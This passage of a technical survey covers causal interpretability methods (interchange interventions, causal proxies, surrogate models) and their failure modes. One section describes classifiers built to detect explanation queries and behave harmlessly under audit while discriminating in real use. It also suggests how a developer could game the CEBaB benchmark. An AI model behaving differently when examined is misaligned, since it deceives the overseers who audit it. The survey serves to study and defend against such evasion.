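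The network's output normally comes from the third unit alone. The first unit contains $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the base is 1, the source is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units. The swap takes the difference between the two hidden states in the first unit and adds half of it to each of the first two units. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output the network would give if $x$ had been replaced, although the third unit still contains 1.

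The next experiment tested for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model has to continue sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the milk to", where the right name is Ann. Earlier research had traced how the model passes on information about which name came first, and found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The table gives the effect of swapping this information in that MLP and in the residual stream, the main hidden state that each layer reads and adds to. A shift of 100 percent means that, on average, the swap removed the model's preference for the right name.

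| What they swapped | Shift in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect downstream | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect downstream | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The block has 3,072 hidden units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Without these dimensions, the learned direction lost most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

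Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third unit is the obvious right answer, but its direction has a part with no effect downstream, because some combinations of the second and third units cancel out in the output. Removing that part cuts the effect of the swap to a fifth, and the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that finding a direction that changes 4 percent of the answers in a model that gets 92 percent right should count as a failure to find anything.

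Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the second objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to the same answer, and that three parts that each shift the preference by half would together change it reliably. This is a fair reason to measure shifts as well as changed answers. The reply does show that the check fails as a general definition, since it fails on the simplest possible example. But the reply doesn't explain one result in the table. Swapping the entire MLP block has no useful effect, so a direction inside it that shifts the preference by 47 percent can't be a good account of what the block normally does. An easy comparison between the learned direction and a swap of the whole component would have exposed this case without any dispute about definitions.

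The two groups agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues trained their own direction there and changed 70 percent of the answers. They also measured at several points within layer 8 and found that the information enters through the attention step, which moves information between tokens. Swap accuracy rose from 11 percent before that layer to 69 percent after it.

### States that the network never reaches by itself

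In the copying network, the second unit is zero for every input, but the swap sets it to 2. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines such departures from a network's normal states, which the 2025 paper also finds in distributed alignment search. These departures can distort the test only if later layers respond to them, so a departure confined to a part of the hidden state that doesn't affect behaviour is harmless.

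Even when every copied value comes from a real input, a swap can create a combination that no real input produces. In Alpaca's task, a price can be below the lower bound or above the upper bound, but never both. Suppose the base price is too high, the source price is too low, and the analyst swaps only the variable for the lower bound. The price in the base prompt then counts as both too low and too high. The symbolic model still outputs "no", but Alpaca has never processed such a price. If Alpaca outputs "yes", the analyst can't tell whether the symbolic model is wrong or the test was unfair.

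Researchers could report results separately for swaps whose combined state could occur naturally and swaps whose combined state could not. They could also measure how far each swapped state is from the nearest natural ones. A symbolic model that fails only on impossible combinations would still describe well how the network handles real prompts.

### Maps that can match any network to any algorithm

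A rotation is a simple way to transform a hidden state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with this freedom and under five assumptions, every network perfectly matches every symbolic algorithm for its task. A match therefore can't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

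The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm itself. Each hidden state belongs to only one input, so the map can identify the input from the state, as in a lookup table. For an adder, the map could then calculate $x + y$ and output the sum as a separate coordinate, even if the network never added $x$ and $y$. After the swap, the map only has to convert the coordinates back into some hidden state that makes the later layers give the right answer.

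The experiments show that ordinary training can find such maps. The maps were reversible neural networks, and the language models came from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. On the two-name task, swap accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the equality task, a small network with random weights reached more than 80 percent. Geiger and colleagues had reported that the equality variables were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third, but with a flexible map, all layers scored close to 100 percent.

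Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. That map might be extremely overfitted and fail on new inputs. But they measured their swap accuracies on held-out examples, so the maps they trained did generalise to new examples of the same kind.

### Several algorithms that pass the same test

Even with simple maps, a network can match more than one algorithm. A third adder stores the three digits in separate units and sums them in a single step. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two units replaces $x + y$ and leaves $z$ alone, so the symbolic model that starts with $x + y$ scores 100 percent. A model that starts with $y + z$ also scores 100 percent when the swap is along the direction halfway between the last two units. Both models describe their swaps correctly and are wrong only if an analyst takes them as the order in which the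 network adds.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many formulas express this function, such as "at least one input is true, and not both" and "only the first input is true, or only the second is". The researchers tested two formulas and found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each formula.

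As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of matches, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. Language models learn far more than four tasks, and nobody knows whether this leaves them with fewer matches or whether their size creates more.

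Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation, as Méloux and colleagues discuss. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network is enough for someone who wants to do only that, and Wu and colleagues defended their method against Makelov and colleagues partly on these grounds. Identifying the algorithm the network runs requires stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. A more promising suggestion is to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states, including those it leaves out.

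### How far restrictions restore the test

Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup tables in the proof by Sutter and colleagues. In their largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their success roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. However, networks may store some variables in a form that no rotation can separate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear parts made the most progress in locating variables in a competition based on *MIB*. Some of that gain may come from finding variables that rotations miss, and some from maps that do part of the computation themselves. Running the same methods on networks with random weights would help separate these two effects.

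Random networks are also a useful control for rotations. Geiger and colleagues found that a rotation could not raise swap accuracy above chance in a small random network, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. When Wu and colleagues repeated their search on a random network of Alpaca's size, swap accuracy was at most 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The scores of 0.70 and 0.72 for the midpoint and the single-unit bracket are therefore little evidence for those hypotheses, but the score of 0.90 for the lower bound is clear evidence.

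Testing on new swaps catches the crudest overfitting. Makelov and colleagues, in one experiment, trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to produce the source's answer. But new examples of the same kind are a weak test for a flexible map, as results from the random Pythia models show. Changing the task's surface features is a harder test. The direction that scored up to 0.69 in the random network dropped to a score of zero when Wu and colleagues ran the checks with new price ranges, added text and different answer words. Nobody appears to have tested the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues with similar changes.

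These precautions make it unlikely that a high score comes from the map or from chance. They do not rule out dormant pathways, since the misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear and in a trained network. They also do not show which of two algorithms is right when both pass. To find out, an analyst needs swaps that would have different results under each algorithm. For example, the analyst can replace $x$ without changing $y$ in an adder that stores all three digits separately, but not in one that has already added them. The second rotation that split BERT's "relation" into two words was a test of this kind.

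Researchers can also build networks that make the test exact. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses image networks that must pass all information through a few two-valued units, so there is no map to learn and a computer can try every permitted intervention. In an audit of 50 such networks, accuracy on new images of the usual kind could not reveal what information a network used. The designers' intended symbolic model made wrong predictions for 52 percent of the interventions that changed one or two variables. Large language models have no such bottleneck, so the choice of map for them remains an assumption that the swaps alone cannot confirm.

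## What agreement between proxy and model leaves undecided

Building a causal proxy does not require swap tests on the original network. Wu and colleagues say that a proxy explains its target because it matches the target's outputs on actual texts and because an analyst can change its hidden states to simulate the target's outputs on counterfactual texts. This treats predicting a model's outputs as a way of explaining the model. Whether that is right depends on whether an explanation should give the size of a concept's effect on the output or describe the computation that produces the output. Gat and colleagues define faithfulness broadly as an accurate description of a model's underlying reasoning, and order-faithfulness is only their minimum requirement for it.

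### One proxy for two different models

Imagine two classifiers that rate restaurant reviews. The concept model judges whether a review is positive, negative or silent about food, service, ambiance and noise, and gives each concept a score of +1, −1 or 0. The word model has a list of positive words and a list of negative words. It scores +1 or −1 for each one it finds, whatever the word describes. Both models then compute

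$$\text{rating} = 3 + 0.5 \times (\text{sum of the scores})$$

An analyst tests them only on reviews that contain exactly one listed word for each concept they mention, and no other listed words. The last two columns of the table show how each rating changes when an editor changes the text to describe all the food as bad.

| Review | Tested | Concept model | Word model | Effect on concept model | Effect on word model |
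|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lobster, lovely decor, rude waiter. | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Excellent soup, friendly waiter. | Yes | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Excellent lobster, rude waiter, terrible cab driver. | No | 3.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Excellent lobster, superb crab, rude waiter. | No | 3.0 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The target affects the proxy's training losses only through its outputs on the training texts, and the effect error only through its outputs on the test texts. The word model and the concept model give the same outputs on all these texts, so any given proxy fits both equally well. Suppose the analyst trains a hidden-state proxy that predicts every tested effect perfectly, and overwriting its food slice with values that represent bad food lowers the rating by one star. Nothing in the word model corresponds to this slice, because the word model doesn't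 compute what "terrible" refers to. The concept model does compute a food score, but the analyst can't tell from the proxy where it does so.

Wu and colleagues initialize each proxy with its target's weights, so the proxies for these two models might keep some differences. But neither proxy is trained to preserve those differences, and the swap loss trains both to store concept information in the same four slices. In BERT, swapping those slices had almost no effect before proxy training.

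The review with two dishes shows that the concept model and the word model differ in their outputs as well as internally. A proxy that had learned "bad food lowers the rating by one star" would predict the correct effect for the concept model but only half the true effect for the word model.

### When the size of the effect is enough

The effect of bad food on a rating is the difference between two outputs. The definition of the individual concept effect does not mention hidden states, so an accurate estimate fully answers how much bad food lowers the rating, whatever the mechanism. If a hiring model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the harm to an applicant is the same whether the model represents gender as a concept or reacts to individual words. Evidence about mechanisms can also be ambiguous, since several algorithms may pass the same swap tests.

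Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, provide strong evidence that an auditor can learn a great deal about a model from its outputs alone. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted error, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 by submitting invented patients and receiving predictions. The surrogates it wrote reproduced, on average, 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. For two neural networks, access to the weights hardly improved the surrogates, which reproduced 95.1 percent of the variation with the weights and 94.7 percent without.

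These conditions were favourable. A patient record consists of 25 listed variables, so an auditor can change the age without changing anything else, whereas changing one concept in a restaurant review requires rewriting the text. The prompt also named the kinds of problem to look for, and a script written for those kinds found all 24 flaws. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to grasp quickly. Fifteen percent of the reported problems that Liu and Yang could check were not in the model. Still, the experiment shows that an auditor can find large errors in a model's behaviour without knowing how the model works inside.

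The defence is even stronger when the proxy replaces its target. If a booking site deploys the hidden-state proxy, overwriting the food slice changes the rating the site publishes. How the old model worked no longer matters, and most proxies give better explanations of their own predictions than of their targets' predictions. The site still has to test the proxy on new kinds of text, such as reviews that praise two dishes.

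### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining one model with another. A surrogate that matched its target everywhere would make the target unnecessary, so any surrogate used alongside its target must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the target in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell which group their case is in.

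*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The study used LIME's explanations as rules for predicting a classifier's positive decisions on three credit datasets. The false positive rates were 19.8, 15.7 and 3.3 percent, so some explanations also fitted people who had received a negative decision.

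Rudin also argues that a nearly perfect imitation can rely on different features from the original. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. Race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so the linear model may have attributed some of their nonlinear effects to race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

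The COMPAS objection applies less to proxies trained on human edits, because those edits change only one concept in a text, whereas ProPublica had to compare different defendants. The objection that surrogates are sometimes wrong applies in full, since the best proxies' predictions for BERT are usually off by more than half the size of a typical effect.

Rudin's alternative is to build a model that people can understand from the start. Three rules based on age and number of past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms Rudin's team compared differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Both examples use data with meaningful features, whereas a restaurant review first has to be turned into concept values. If a neural network does this, part of the system is still a black box. Replacing BERT with its proxy doesn't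 meet Rudin's demand either, because the proxy is another 12-layer network.

An analyst who can still run the target model can use it to check any important prediction on an edited review, and so needs the proxy only to help choose which edits to try.

### Surrogates that diverge on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified copies of a network still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers to produce the correct closing brackets in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention step that selects which earlier bracket to match by keeping only a few main directions in the numbers it uses.

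When only four directions were kept, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original almost 100 percent of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified network often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, which forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket, would have led them to overestimate it. That version matched the original well on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, where the original got about 75 percent right.

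Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. When they simplified one attention head that helps copy earlier names, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75 percent of repeated words in Java and as few as 61 percent in other programming languages. They counted only cases the original got right. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

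Simplifying a network seems to keep the features it represents most strongly, which may not include all the features it needs for difficult cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this in a small network. When only the two main directions of variation in its hidden states were kept, the network still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. A causal proxy is as large as its target, so it need not lose features this way, but it can still behave differently from the target wherever its training pairs don't constrain it.

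More recent studies show that an average over many inputs can hide where a surrogate fails. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The network was trained only on the middle 80 percent of the income range. The surrogate reproduced about 65 percent of the variation in the network's predictions for that range and for the top tenth of incomes, but only 29 percent for the bottom tenth.

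Errors can also concentrate around the input that an analyst wants to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) chose 50 points where a classifier was undecided between two classes and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared error in the predicted probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen point. On a scale where 0 means no improvement over a constant prediction and 1 means perfect agreement with the classifier, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the point. Under Burger's sampling, only about 4 percent of the neighbourhood's test points lie that close, so they barely affect the overall score. Similarly, a low average effect error across restaurant reviews could hide large errors on rare types of review.

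A surrogate may also match a model's outputs but compute them differently. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a distilled version with half as many layers, on the task of continuing number sequences. DistilGPT2 had no counterpart to an attention head that GPT-2 uses to track earlier numbers, and it relied more heavily on fewer components.

Olah (2025) gives a simpler example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that describes its results as very preliminary. The original model computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one combination of inputs made up 5 percent of the training data, the surrogate developed a unit that recognised the whole combination, although the original doesn't treat it specially. Training rewarded surrogates for having few active units, which favoured memorising the combination.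 *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that related surrogates can replace a multi-step computation with one-step shortcuts that give the same answers, and finds preliminary signs of this in real language models.

Olah also trained the surrogate to match how strongly each output responds to small changes in each input, which largely removed the memorised combination. A causal proxy's counterfactual loss also compares responses to changes, but the changes are large and cover only the listed concepts. This loss could distinguish the concept model from the word model only if the training pairs included texts such as the review with two dishes.

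*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains a small model to imitate parts of a larger model's internal computation as well as its outputs. These models outperformed models trained on outputs alone. The hidden-state proxy could not fully adopt this approach because it is designed to have concept slices, which its target lacks.

Knowing the mechanism can help even someone who cares only about outputs. An analyst who knew that a classifier counts words could predict the effect of the second dish without testing it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols and recalling facts. On unfamiliar kinds of data, predictions based on internal variables that affect the answer were more accurate than those based on features chosen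 without regard to cause.

### Classifiers that recognise a test

A developer can also cause such a divergence on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate in real use but look harmless when someone tries to explain them. LIME and SHAP, another widely used explanation method, both query a classifier with altered copies of an input. These copies often look unlike real data, so a second classifier can learn to detect them. The combined system is

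$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ decides purely by race or gender, and $\psi$ uses a harmless feature. The table shows how often the sensitive feature was no longer the most important one in the explanations, and how often the combined system made the same decision as $f$ on real data.

| Dataset | LIME fooled | Same decisions as $f$ | SHAP fooled | Same decisions as $f$ |
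|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

The developer could deceive LIME without changing how the system discriminated. Deceiving SHAP was harder. On the crime data, the system succeeded every time but made a different decision from $f$ in a quarter of real cases.

Artificial inputs are often easy to recognise. When Burger generated census records by adding random noise to real ones, 73 percent violated physical constraints, for example by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help.

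Human edits of reviews look far more like real data, which should make this attack harder. Slack and colleagues found that the attack on LIME required a detector with an F1 score of about 0.8, and nobody appears to have tried to build one for edited reviews. Texts rewritten by a language model may be easier to detect, because these models tend to correct typos. A dishonest developer could also store all 15,089 texts of the public CEBaB benchmark and make the classifier treat them differently from other reviews. A proxy trained and tested on those texts would then have a low effect error but describe only the classifier's behaviour during the audit. Auditors can make this harder by writing new edits and keeping them private.

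### How price can be mistaken for ambiance

Even with an honest developer and familiar texts, an explanation depends on its list of concepts. The causal graph for restaurant reviews, for example, leaves out the price of a meal. Price is part of the diner's experience, but in the graph that experience affects the text only through four concepts, and price isn't one of them. Price can't be counted among the writing conditions either, because the graph treats those as independent of the concepts, and restaurants with beautiful rooms are often expensive.

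Suppose a target model ignores ambiance and gives 4 stars to reviews that don't complain about the price and 3 stars to reviews that do. Of the reviews that praise the ambiance, 60 percent complain about the price, compared with 20 percent of the reviews that criticise the ambiance. All other concepts are the same across the reviews.

For a proxy trained on sampled pairs, the best prediction for "ambiance ← positive" is the target's average rating of reviews with those labels, which is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 4 = 3.4$ stars. The table shows the resulting explanations for reviews that criticise the ambiance.

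| Original review | Share | Target's rating | Predicted rating | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the price | 80% | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Complains about the price | 20% | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

On average, the proxy predicts that better ambiance lowers the rating by 0.4 stars, but this effect comes entirely from price. Training on more pairs would make the estimate more precise but no more correct, because the pairs are matched only on the listed concepts, which don't include price. Testing on sampled pairs would appear to confirm the estimate, because those pairs differ in price in the same way.

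Human edits can prevent this mistake. If a crowdworker improves the decor and leaves the complaint about the bill unchanged, the target's rating stays the same, and the proxy learns that ambiance has no effect. But some words convey both ambiance and price. A worker who changes "cheap plastic chairs" to "elegant leather chairs" also makes the restaurant seem more expensive, and the benchmark counts the combined effect as an effect of ambiance.

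Even perfect edits of the four listed concepts would not show that price determines the rating. The proxy would correctly estimate no effect for any of the four, and the analyst would still not know why one review got 3 stars and another 4. Comparing reviews with the same labels but different ratings could suggest price as a candidate. To test it, the analyst could have crowdworkers change only the comments about price in a review, then run the target on both versions.
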